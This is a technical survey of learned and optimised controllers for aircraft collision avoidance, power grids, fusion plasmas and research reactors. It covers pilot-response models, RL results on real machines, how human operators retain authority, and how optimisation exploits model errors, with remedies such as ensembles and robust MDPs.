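Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016), in *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, propose a compromise for regulators who distrust a table of numbers. They keep a simple rule that steers an aircraft to miss the intruder by a set distance, and use dynamic programming only to vary that distance during the encounter. The designer can then adjust the penalty for a near mid-air collision until the system reaches the desired risk ratio. In simulations with perfect sensors and no vertical movement,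 the optimised version was safer and less disruptive than the rule with a fixed distance. Sunberg and colleagues argue that regulators who trust the rule for a range of distances should also trust the optimised version, but a rule that is safe at each fixed distance could still behave badly when the distance changes from second to second.

### Pilots who respond late or not at all

These calculations all depend on how the pilot responds to the advice. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced the fixed five-second delay with a random one in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. After a first advisory, their simulated pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. After a change of advisory, the chance is one in four, for an average of three seconds. In one version of the model, a pilot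 who has not yet reacted to the change stops following any advisory. In another, the pilot may keep following the old one, which is more dangerous if the system has just reversed it.

The system cannot directly observe whether a pilot is following an advisory, so it treats the pilot's response as a hidden state and updates the probability of each response from the aircraft's vertical speed. If the aircraft keeps flying level after an advisory to descend, the probability that the pilot is complying stays close to zero. The system can then use this probability to strengthen or reverse the advisory, without a special rule for pilots who do not comply.

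Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer optimised one table for the fixed delay and others for random delays, then tested each with different simulated pilots in half a million encounters. The table below gives NMACs per million encounters and includes only the first of the random-delay versions.

| Simulated pilots | Optimised for fixed delay | Optimised for random delay | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay | 58 | 59 | 113 |
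| Random delay, may ignore all advisories after a change | 140 | 72 | 269 |
| Random delay, may continue with old advisory | 93 | 65 | 206 |

The table optimised for a fixed delay worked well only if pilots had that delay. Its NMAC rate more than doubled with the first kind of random pilot. The table optimised for random delays did about equally well with fixed-delay pilots and had roughly half as many NMACs with the first kind of random pilot. It alerted in somewhat more encounters, 12.9% compared with 11.5%, but still far fewer than the 47.5% for TCAS.

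Pilots modelled as responding at random times are still quite cooperative. If a pilot has a one-in-six chance of responding each second, the chance of no response after 20 seconds is only about 3%. A crew that has decided to follow a controller instead, as at Überlingen, may not respond at all. Stroeve's simulations included pilots who decide only once whether to follow advisories, and also varied how quickly and how strongly pilots respond. In encounters between two aircraft with the same system, pilot behaviour was typically the largest source of remaining risk and mattered much more than whether the aircraft carried TCAS or ACAS Xa.

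A late response can be worse than no response. In one of Stroeve's encounters, two descending aircraft with ACAS Xa passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally. When one pilot ignored the advice, the system reversed the other aircraft's advisory to a climb, and they still passed 450 feet apart. In another run, the same pilot responded slowly. By the time that aircraft began to level off, the other was already climbing to compensate, and the two had a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

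## Learned controllers for power grids, fusion plasmas and reactors

ACAS X can store its decisions in a table because its designers reduced an encounter to a few variables. Many energy systems are hard to reduce this way. On the TCV tokamak, an experimental fusion device in Lausanne, a controller has to work from 92 measurements. Even if each could take only two values, a table would need 2⁹² entries, or about 5 × 10²⁷. Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces the table with a neural network that calculates an action from the measurements, including combinations absent from its training. Engineers therefore have no list of the controller's decisions to check before they switch it on.

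### Simulator, reward and two networks

During training, the simulator gives the policy network simulated sensor readings, and the network returns an action or a probability for each possible action. Many methods also train a value network, which estimates the total discounted reward the current policy will collect from a given state onwards.

The training program lets the policy act in the simulator and calculates, after each step,

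δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor, and V(s) and V(s′) are the value network's estimates before and after the step. The Bellman equation uses the same terms, but averages over every possible next state instead of using one sampled step. A positive δ means the step turned out better than the value network had predicted.

Suppose the value network estimates the value of a power grid's current state as 50. The policy opens a switch, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state with an estimated value of 52. With γ = 0.99, δ is 1 + 0.99 × 52 − 50 = 2.48. The program adjusts the policy network to open that switch more often in similar states, and it raises the value network's estimate for the first state. It repeats this for millions of steps, often in many copies of the simulator at once.

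Only the policy network goes into the finished controller, so the value network can be large and slow, and it can use information from the simulator that no real sensor provides. The reward serves the same purpose as the penalties in ACAS X and needs the same patient tuning, because it is the training program's only information about what the designers want.

### Switching power lines in a simulated grid

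Power on a grid divides among the available paths according to their reactance, a measure of how strongly each one opposes alternating current, so operators cannot choose which line carries it. Suppose two 150-megawatt generators at one substation supply a city over two lines, and line A has half the reactance of line B. Line A then carries 200 megawatts and line B carries 100, which overloads line A if its limit is 180.

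One remedy is redispatch, in which the operator cuts the two generators' output by 30 megawatts in total and pays a plant near the city to produce 30 more. This brings line A down to 180 megawatts. A cheaper remedy uses the substation's two busbars, the heavy conductors that lines and generators connect to. If the operator puts one generator and line A on the first busbar, and the other generator and line B on the second, each line carries 150 megawatts and the operator doesn't have to pay another plant. But losing line A would now also cut off a generator.

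Switching is cheap, but there are many ways to do it. With two busbars, a substation with 10 connections has 2⁹ = 512 configurations, and one with 20 connections has more than half a million. Human operators mostly rely on switching actions they know from experience, and pay for redispatch when those aren't enough.

RTE, the French transmission operator, began the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions in 2019 to see whether learning algorithms could make better use of the options available to grid operators. Entrants work with Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE that advances in five-minute steps. At each step, the entrant's program receives data on generation, demand, the state of the substations, and the flow on each line as a fraction of its limit. The program can reconfigure a substation, switch a line in or out, or redispatch generators. Later contests added batteries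 and the curtailment of wind and solar power.

If a line stays overloaded for several steps, the simulator disconnects it. Its power moves to other lines, which may overload in turn, and the run ends if the grid can no longer supply its customers. The contest score counts the cost of energy losses, redispatch and blackouts. Entrants can train on any reward, and a common choice is the spare capacity on the lines. In one track of a 2020 contest, an adversary inside the simulator also disconnected lines while the entrants' programs ran the grid.

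The successful entries combined a neural network with explicit checks. Grid2Op lets a program simulate an action on a forecast of the next step before taking it, which makes a short form of model predictive control possible. The runner-up in the adversarial track started with more than 60,000 possible substation actions. By simulating them in many difficult situations, its designers found 208 that were often useful. They trained a network to imitate a search over those 208 and improved it with RL. When a line was close to its limit, the final program simulated the actions the network ranked highest and carried out the best one. Otherwise, it mostly left the grid alone.

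Bo Zhou and colleagues at Baidu, who won both tracks of that contest, split the task between a network and a planner in a similar way in *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management*, published in 2021. The network proposes a set of actions, and the planner simulates each and selects the safest. Because gradients cannot pass through the selection step, they trained the network with an evolutionary method. They made many slightly altered copies of it, ran each through the simulator, and moved the weights towards those of the copies that scored well.

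Matthias Dorfer and colleagues, who won the 2022 contest, looked further ahead. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* adapts the method DeepMind used to master chess and Go, in which a neural network guides a search through sequences of moves. In their experiments, switching reduced the average amount of redispatch needed by 60%.

How much of this success comes from learning is less clear. In *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), Malte Lehna and colleagues compared the 2020 runner-up's program with a purely rule-based version that simulated actions and picked the best. After they improved the rule-based version by 27%, largely by prioritizing configurations that would survive the loss of a line, the two performed about equally well, but the RL version was much faster.

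On this evidence, the network helps mainly by shortening the list of actions worth simulating. That could still matter a great deal on a real grid. Applying the N-1 check to 1,000 candidate actions on a grid of 10,000 elements takes 10 million simulations, and an overload may leave only minutes to run them.

### What grid operators have tried

In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, which describes RTE's 2021 contest, Antoine Marot and colleagues wrote that operators would remain in charge of taking action for the foreseeable future because the reliability requirements were so high. They therefore changed the task so that a program could raise an alarm when it had low confidence in its own next actions. Each alarm used up part of a limited budget that represented the operator's attention, so a program that raised alarms all the time would soon have none left for a real emergency.

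TenneT, the Dutch high-voltage grid operator, developed GridOptions, a tool that searches for switching plans a day ahead and presents several for staff to choose from. This gives them enough time to check a plan with conventional software and reject it if necessary. The European project AI4REALNET is developing AI assistants for the people who run power grids, railways and air traffic control.

Grid control also remains hard for RL in simulation. In 2025 Enrico Marchesini and colleagues released RL2Grid, a benchmark built on RTE's simulator with the help of grid operators. They tested the usual RL algorithms on it and concluded that real systems would need new methods.

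Most machine learning in grid operations informs human decisions rather than controlling the grid directly. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reviews the options for ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, with some 1,250 generating units. It lists two current uses: forecasting how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large, flexible customers will draw, and detecting anomalies in market prices. ERCOT describes RL as a technique that could help to balance supply and demand or set prices, but says that when reliability is crucial, experts may hesitate to trust recommendations they can't understand. A bad forecast can still lead to a bad decision, but people have a chance to notice the error before acting on it.

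### Shaping a plasma at TCV

RL has controlled real machines in fusion experiments. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its nuclei, inside a ring-shaped chamber. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes it unstable. If it drifts slightly up or down, the magnetic forces push it further in that direction, and the displacement grows exponentially unless the tokamak's magnetic coils correct it.

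Engineers normally build several controllers for the position, current and shape of the plasma, and software that estimates the shape from magnetic measurements in real time. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, published in 2022, Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced all of these with one network. It took 92 measurements and the desired plasma properties as inputs, and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

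The reward combined several measures of how closely the plasma matched its targets, including those for its current, position and points along its boundary. A training run ended early, with a penalty, if the plasma or the coils went beyond set limits. The simulator calculated how the plasma, the coils and the metal vessel affected each other. The designers varied plasma properties that they could not know exactly, and steered the policy away from conditions that the simulator represented poorly. The policy network had to be small enough to finish each calculation within a tenth of a millisecond, but the value network was larger and had a memory of earlier steps.

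The trained network then ran on TCV with no further learning on the machine. A conventional controller formed each plasma and handed control to the network at a preset time. In one demonstration, the error in the plasma current was about 0.6% of its target, and the plasma's boundary was off by about 8 millimetres, or 3% of half the vessel's width. With different rewards, the same method produced plasmas of several shapes. In the most unusual test, it held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for 200 milliseconds.

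Reinforcement learning (RL) changed how controllers are designed more than how accurate they can be. Conventional methods can hold most of these plasma shapes as well, but a new shape may need much new engineering, whereas the RL designers had to specify a reward and retrain. Training was slow, and the controller left small, persistent errors in the plasma current. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Brendan Tracey and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems, improving shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and cutting the training time for new tasks by a factor of three or more.

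### Steering around an instability at DIII-D

The TCV simulator uses well-understood equations for magnetic fields, but tearing instabilities are harder to calculate. They occur when magnetic field lines in the plasma break and reconnect, which lets heat escape and can lead to a disruption, the sudden loss of the whole plasma. Higher pressure produces more fusion but makes tearing more likely.

Jaemin Seo, SangKyeun Kim and colleagues used a learned model as their simulator in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024). They trained the model on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of tearing a short time ahead. They then trained a policy by having it act in this model. The policy observed profiles of properties such as temperature, density and rotation across the plasma. It could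 change only the power of the particle beams that heat the plasma and how triangular the plasma's cross-section should be. Existing controllers carried out these instructions.

The reward was

R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is a normalised measure of pressure, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing, and k is a threshold chosen by the designers. With k = 0.5, a plasma with β = 2.3 and T = 0.3 earns 2.3. If T rises to 0.7, the reward drops to −0.2 and pressure no longer counts for anything, so the policy has to reduce the risk first. A higher threshold allows more pressure at more risk.

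At DIII-D, the policy kept the predicted likelihood of tearing below the threshold under conditions that favour tearing, while the plasma stayed in a high-performance state. A comparison discharge (one pulse of plasma) under conventional control developed a tearing instability and disrupted. The predicted likelihood is weak evidence on its own because it comes from the model used to train the policy. The absence of tearing in the real plasma is better evidence, but the experiment included too few discharges to establish how often the policy would fail.

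### A single coil voltage at EXL-50U

*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that used RL only to stop the plasma from drifting up or down, and compared it with good alternatives. Vertical drift is a serious problem on EXL-50U, which belongs to the Chinese company ENN. In one series of 251 discharges, 95 ended in disruption, and loss of vertical control accounted for 77% of those.

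The machine normally uses a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which calculates a correction from the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. It holds some plasmas to within millimetres, but those in the "divertor" configuration, which guides exhaust to a separate part of the vessel, commonly keep oscillating by about 5 centimetres.

Xing and colleagues built a simulator from the equations of the coils, vessel and plasma, and set it up using reconstructions of real discharges. The simulator treats the plasma as a rigid body. They used it to compare RL with the PID controller and a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which calculates the optimal response for a linear model with quadratic costs. All three had the same limits on coil voltage and the same imperfect measurements. RL tracked the target about as accurately as PID and used the coil less.

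On the real machine, the plasma might behave slightly differently and leave the policy with a constant error. The designers therefore added a simple integral term outside the network. This term builds up while an error remains, which pushes the error towards zero. The RL policy controlled the plasma during parts of more than ten real discharges and kept it stable during those periods. In seven discharges that Xing and colleagues selected as representative, the average error was typically between 1 and 5 millimetres, comparable to PID, and the policy again used the coil less.

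With help from one of the oldest devices in control engineering, a learned controller matched a well-established one on real equipment, under conditions that allowed a comparison. It saved effort but did not improve precision, and the result is useful partly because it is modest. Stability during a chosen period is a different measure from the share of discharges that disrupt.

### The Purdue reactor test

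Learned controllers have been studied for longer in nuclear fission, but with fewer experiments. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) traces work on neural networks for reactor control back to at least the 1990s and notes that several RL studies report better tracking than PID controllers with fixed settings. A fixed PID controller is easy to outperform when conditions change, but it is the relevant baseline for existing plants. Their control systems are typically classical and often based on PID, as *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (Rigby, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) notes.

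*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses simulations to test RL on very small reactors that adjust their power by turning drums around the core. As the simulated power measurements became noisier, RL kept errors lower than PID and moved the drums less. Several cooperating policies also learned to turn the drums independently while keeping the reactor symmetric, which a single policy failed to do. The paper leaves experiments on real equipment for later work.

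One such experiment took place on PUR-1, a research reactor under the Purdue campus in Indiana. Its output would power only about ten microwave ovens, according to Purdue University's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026). The reactor dates from 1962, but since 2019 it has had the only fully digital control system that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has licensed for a reactor.

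Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced in July that computers in Idaho had adjusted the power of the PUR-1 research reactor in real time, through a cloud service in Virginia, without anyone at the reactor moving a control rod. In September, Patel (2026) reported what appears to be the same demonstration in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*.

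The team began with a conventional digital control loop, then added an RL model that ran in software simulating the reactor's physics. Idaho National Laboratory described this as making the loop "further autonomous", which suggests that RL supplemented the loop rather than replacing it. The aim was to hold the power steady by reducing small fluctuations. The laboratory did not report the size of the adjustments, the remaining error or the duration of the test, and it did not compare the two stages. The test therefore shows that the remote connection worked and that RL took part, but not whether RL improved control.

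### What the controller at PUR-1 could move

The commands moved an auxiliary rod, not the reactor's own control rods. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes this rod as a sealed plastic container of indium foils on a motorised arm. Moving it displaces some of the water that slows neutrons, which changes the power slightly. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link, and commands can return only to the separate equipment that moves the rod. The reactor's safety systems retained final authority throughout.

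A digital twin, a simulation that real measurements keep up to date, supplies the controllers with estimates and forecasts. Theos and colleagues designed theirs to work with PID, reinforcement learning or model predictive control. The model predictive controller works within limits on the reactor's power, on how fast the power may change, and on reactivity, a measure of how far the chain reaction is from holding steady. Over two full cycles of raising and lowering power, the twin's estimate of power differed from the measured value by 9.2% on average. The estimate is accurate enough to follow the reactor's behavior, but the error is large for a controller meant to remove small fluctuations, so the controller has to rely heavily on live measurements.

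The system has one second to complete a cycle. In an earlier test, sending up to 2,000 encrypted signals from the reactor took about 390 milliseconds on average, which leaves about 610 milliseconds for everything else. The power and reactivity calculations finished within that time. Drawing the three-dimensional neutron map on the operator's screen sometimes took longer, although the map itself was available to other programs.

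One second is slow for controlling a tokamak, but delayed neutrons make it fast enough for a reactor. About 0.75% of the neutrons in PUR-1 appear some time after the fission that caused them, many of them several seconds later. As long as a change in reactivity is well below that fraction, the power rises slowly. Using the data that Theos and colleagues give for PUR-1, the standard equation for reactor growth shows that a change equal to 8% of the delayed fraction would double the power about every 70 seconds if nothing counteracted it. Above the full fraction, the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, and the relevant time falls to between a millionth and a ten-thousandth of a second. A rod that can make only small changes in reactivity therefore protects the experiment regardless of the controller's quality.

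A related Purdue project uses the approach that worked in the grid competitions. In the design, which Chatzidakis (2026) presented in March, fixed, human-written rules first restrict the possible control actions. A neural network then forecasts what each remaining action would do. The program rules out any action that would break a human-written safety constraint, scores the others and selects the one with the highest score.

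### AI for the people in nuclear control rooms

Commercial nuclear plants use AI mostly for work with documents. Diablo Canyon in California was the first US nuclear plant to install a generative AI system on site. The system, made by Atomic Canyon, helps staff search the plant's large archive of technical and regulatory papers. PG&E, which operates the plant, has described the system as a way to find information and said that employees still make the decisions.

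PUR-1 has a similar assistant, a language model that answers operators' plain-language questions from logs, technical specifications, procedures and live data. It also displays the passages it used, so if it misreads a procedure, an operator can check the answer against the source before acting. Nobody can check each action of an RL policy that moves a rod every second, so the policy's limits have to be built into the equipment.

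*Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (2026) discusses OAPS, a tool for pressurised-water reactors that must vary their output to follow demand. Operators can balance the reactor with the turbine by moving groups of control rods or changing the boron concentration in the cooling water, and the two methods interact in complicated ways. OAPS predicts the results over a long period and recommends a strategy in real time, which the operators can choose whether to follow. The main difficulty is computing time, since a detailed reactor model is slow to simulate and late advice is useless.

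The people developing reactor automation also speak of assistance. Chris Ritter, who directs AI work at Idaho National Laboratory, said that a good enough model could eventually "let AI safely assist in operating" a reactor. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up nuclear construction and operation with AI, refers to workflows with a human in the loop. But Larson (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* that Microsoft's $60 million partnership with the department covers automated reactor control as well as licensing documents.

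The role of human operators could also change. Chatzidakis told Purdue University that staff in one control room might monitor several small reactors hundreds or thousands of miles away, which would reduce costs. Each operator would then have less attention to give each reactor. RTE's competition also treated operators' attention as scarce and set a budget for it.

### The cost of a mistake and the time to correct it

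| Controller | Time between decisions | Likely cost of a bad action | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid switching in L2RPN | 5 minutes | On a real grid, overloads and possibly a blackout | Check an action first, and often reverse it |
| Plasma shape at TCV | 0.1 milliseconds | A lost discharge and stress on the machine | Set limits beforehand |
| Tearing avoidance at DIII-D | Tens of milliseconds | A disruption | Set limits beforehand |
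| Auxiliary rod at PUR-1 | About 1 second | A small change in power, or an unplanned shutdown | Take over or shut the reactor down |

RL has directly controlled tokamaks, where nobody could intervene during a discharge, while grid operators have used it only in simulations and for advice. A grid operator has minutes to review a proposed switching action and can often undo it, so the time available for human review has not been the main factor in where RL gets direct control.

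The consequences of failure explain this better. A research tokamak runs in short pulses, and its operators expect to lose some of them. They could never control it manually, so a learned controller replaces another automatic one rather than a person. On a real grid, a bad switching action could cut off customers who never agreed to be part of an experiment. Operators can also have less time to correct it than it seems, because each line that trips may overload the next, and they may spend the first few minutes working out what happened.

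PUR-1 is an example of how to limit in advance the harm a controller's mistakes could cause. The reactor is small, the rod has little effect, and an independent system can shut everything down. These conditions would not automatically carry over to a commercial plant, where a controller would need to change the power by a large amount to be useful for following demand.

Fusion may lose its advantage as it approaches commercial use. Xing and colleagues warn that uncontrolled vertical movement of the plasma can already put severe electromagnetic loads on EXL-50U and threaten its structure. At JET, a large European tokamak, better operating methods cut the share of discharges that disrupted from about 15% to below 4% over a decade. A pulsed power station would spend much of its time under repair if one in 25 pulses disrupted.

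## When the model is wrong

The DIII-D policy for avoiding tearing instabilities, like every policy that engineers compute from a model or train in a simulator, is optimal for the real system only if the model is right. But optimisation tends to lead the system to states where the model is wrong.

### How optimisation finds errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are equally good in reality, and the model's estimate of each plan's value is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the highest, which is typically too high by about 2.5. An RL program compares far more alternatives, and it can steer the system towards any state for which the model is too favourable.

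Researchers call this model exploitation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as a model ranking one policy above another when the second performs better in the real system. ("World model" is another name for a learned model that predicts the results of actions, often from images or other raw sensor data.) The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, a model ranks at least one pair in the wrong order unless it ranks all policies exactly as reality does or treats them all as equal. An imperfect model that distinguishes between any policies therefore can't have only the potentially harmless flaw of failing to tell some apart. This remains true if the planner considers only near-optimal policies.

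Part of the cause is how engineers train models. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points out that they fit the model to minimise prediction error, while the planner maximises reward, and reducing the error does not necessarily increase the reward.

Errors also build up over time, because a planner that looks several steps ahead uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. If each one-step prediction is off by at most ε, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by L at every step, the error after H steps is at most

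ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. With ε = 0.01, the error can reach 11.6 after 50 steps if L = 1.1, but it never exceeds 0.1 if L = 0.9. Earlier errors grow in a vertically stretched plasma without active control and shrink in a tank of water cooling to room temperature.

Planning over short horizons helps when the model is wrong. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards on a simulated task of swinging a two-link pendulum upright and found only small differences. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that its controller looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step.

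### A bound on the damage

A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how far a wrong transition model can distort the value of a policy. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1. In each state, add up the differences between the true and modelled probabilities of every next state, and let ε be the largest such total. The policy's value in the model then differs from its true value by at most

γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

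The square comes from two effects. With a discount factor of γ, roughly 1/(1 − γ) future steps count, and at each of them the model can misplace a fraction ε/2 of the probability. On that fraction, the policy can lose all the reward it would have earned from then on, which is also at most 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.045 at γ = 0.9 and about 5 at γ = 0.99. The highest possible value rises from 10 to 100, so the bound grows from under 0.5% to about 5% of that value.

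For larger errors the formula overcounts, because it allows the model to misplace the same probability repeatedly. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the exact limit when the rewards are known:

1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, this gives about 50, compared with 99 from the older formula. Lobel and Parr show that no tighter bound is possible by constructing a case that reaches it. A state gives a reward of 1 per step forever in one model, but in the other it has a probability of ε/2 per step of moving to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. The most damaging error of a given size is therefore to miss a small chance of permanent breakdown.

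A policy that is optimal in the model can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the bound on the error in the model's value estimates, because the model may overrate the policy it favors and underrate the best one.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a rule for how far ahead to plan from the exact limit. If the model misplaces at most a fraction δ of the probability in any state, no reversal larger than κ can occur if the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is less than √(κ/δ). A grid controller that plans a day ahead in five-minute steps has a horizon of 288 steps. To rule out reversals worth more than one step's maximum reward with this rule, its model would have to misplace less than 1/83,000 of the probability in every state.

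The difficult requirement is that the model be accurate in every state. Engineers usually judge a model by its average error on recorded data, which comes from operators who were trying to avoid trouble. Suppose a model is perfect except in one state, which accounts for one in 10,000 recorded steps. In that state, it predicts that the system will keep running, but the system always fails. The average error over the records is only 0.0002, but the largest error is 2, the maximum possible. If the model predicts a high reward from that state, the planner will choose actions that lead there as often as possible.

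*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns about one-step predictions that look accurate on average. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe to use.

### A plant with no recorded trips

In another example with invented numbers, a power plant earns 100 per step at full output and 98 at reduced output, where trips (automatic shutdowns) are rare enough to ignore. A trip costs 20,000. The plant has run at full output for 10,000 steps without a trip, so the point estimate of the trip probability there is zero. Under that estimate, full output is worth 100 per step and is the better choice.

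However, the records are compatible with a trip probability of up to 3 in 10,000, according to the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, trips would subtract an average of 0.0003 × 20,000 = 6 per step. Full output would then be worth 94, less than reduced output.

The best choice changes at a trip probability of 1 in 10,000 per step, where the expected cost of trips equals the extra income of 2. A plant with that probability would still have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps without a trip. An assessor who started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now expect one trip in about 10,000 steps, which makes the two options almost exactly equal. The records don't show which option is better, so the decision depends on how the operator treats the remaining uncertainty.

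### Measuring what the model does not know

One remedy is to estimate epistemic uncertainty along with each prediction. An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train separately, often on different random resamples of the same data. If model i predicts the next state with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the variance of the combined prediction is

mean of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The mean of the σᵢ² estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement among the μᵢ estimates epistemic uncertainty.

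A Gaussian process produces a similar estimate from a single model. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), which specifies how closely the unknown function's values at two inputs are related. After observations at a set of inputs X, the remaining variance at x is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)[K + σₙ²I]⁻¹k(X, x)

where K contains the kernel values between the observations, σₙ² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. Suppose there is one observation, the noise variance is 0.01 and the variance was 1 everywhere beforehand. It drops to 0.20 at an input whose kernel value with the observation is 0.9, but only to 0.99 where the kernel value is 0.1. The exact calculation becomes slow for large data sets, because its cost grows with the cube of the number of observations.

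A planner can subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the uncertainty u is high:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Alternatively, the training program can draw a different model from the ensemble for each simulated run, so the policy has to work in every model.

Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, compared these approaches for controlling how fast the plasma in DIII-D rotates at each distance from its centre. Existing simulators do not predict this rotation accurately. They trained 25 models on about 18,000 past discharges, then trained a policy on simulated runs that each used one of the models. This policy had a tracking error of 29.5, compared with 33.0 for MOBILE and 84.6 for MOPO, which both penalise uncertainty. RAMBO, which trains the policy against an adversarially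 altered model, had an error of 40.1, and imitating past operation gave 36.5.

Sonker and colleagues attribute the conservative methods' poor results to excessive caution. But they measured those results inside the learned models, so the test could not detect a policy that exploited errors the models shared, which is what the penalties are meant to prevent.

On the real tokamak, the policy responded to target changes in a physically sensible way but left a steady offset. It had trained mostly on smooth profiles that software reconstructs after an experiment, but during the discharge it received noisier real-time estimates. The 25 models described the plasma differently, but their differences did not cover the mismatch between reconstructed and real-time profiles. Xing and colleagues added an integral term to deal with constant errors on EXL-50U, although their controller adjusted only one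 coil voltage.

The DIII-D group addressed the mismatch in a follow-up, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu et al., 2026). They used data from about 5,000 discharges to train a network that converts reconstructed profiles into realistic real-time ones, including their noise. During training, the policy receives the converted profiles, while the plasma model and the reward use the clean ones. The policy also receives a summary of the discharge so far, because two plasmas can look the same at one moment and then evolve differently. These changes improved tracking in offline tests, and runs on DIII-D showed that the method was feasible under difficult actuator conditions.

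An ensemble would not help the power plant's operator. Any resample of 10,000 steps without a trip also contains no trips, so every model would give the same estimate, a trip probability of zero.

### Planning for the worst plausible model

A robust MDP replaces the single transition model with a set 𝒫 of plausible models and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value:

max_π min_{P ∈ 𝒫} E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

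If the set for the power plant contains every trip probability from 0 to 3 in 10,000, the worst-case value is 94 for full output and 98 for reduced output, so the robust policy reduces output. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that if the procedure for building the set from data captures the true model 95% of the time, the policy achieves at least its calculated worst-case value at least 95% of the time.

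For an arbitrary set 𝒫, merely calculating the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. Most methods therefore assume rectangularity: the set must include every combination of the plausible transition probabilities in different states. A computer can then find the worst case for each state separately. If the set also treats the actions in each state independently, the Bellman equation becomes

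V(s) = maxₐ min_{p ∈ 𝒫(s,a)} Σₛ′ p(s′)[ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

A common choice for 𝒫(s, a) is the set of all distributions whose total difference from the estimated one is at most ε. The minimum is then easy to find by moving ε/2 of the probability from the best next states to the worst. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) describes two other ways to define the set, using ranges for the model's parameters or limits on moments such as the mean and variance.

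Rectangularity makes the problem solvable but the robust policy more cautious. Suppose an aircraft's weight is unknown. If it is heavy, it climbs slowly, and if it is light, gusts throw it about more. A rectangular set includes an aircraft that is heavy whenever it needs to climb and light whenever it meets a gust, so the policy has to guard against an aircraft that cannot exist.

A robust policy can also be too cautious if it ignores what the operator will learn. In an example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, but the operator does not know which action is rewarded. The same choice recurs every two steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy that ignores past results picks at random each time and guarantees a value of 2.37. A policy that picks at random once, observes the result and then keeps to the better action guarantees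 4.29. Knowing the better action from the start would give a value of 4.74.

Distributionally robust planning is usually less extreme than a robust MDP. It maximises the lowest expected value over a set of probability distributions on the possible models. This is ordinary averaging if the set contains only one distribution, and a robust MDP if it contains every distribution over 𝒫. If experts with different priors expect between 0.5 and 1.5 trips per 10,000 steps at the power plant, the lowest expected value of full output is 97, compared with 94 in the robust MDP and 100 from the point estimate.

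*Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (Loureiro and Cunis, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability of entering an unsafe region, for problems such as satellite collisions. The bound holds for all initial distributions with given moments, or with moments in given ranges. Analysts more commonly assume that the error in an object's initial position follows a normal distribution, and then simulate many samples. One of the paper's case studies is an object in orbit. The bound covers only uncertainty about the starting state, so the equations of motion still have to be correct.

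### Limiting risk instead of maximising an average

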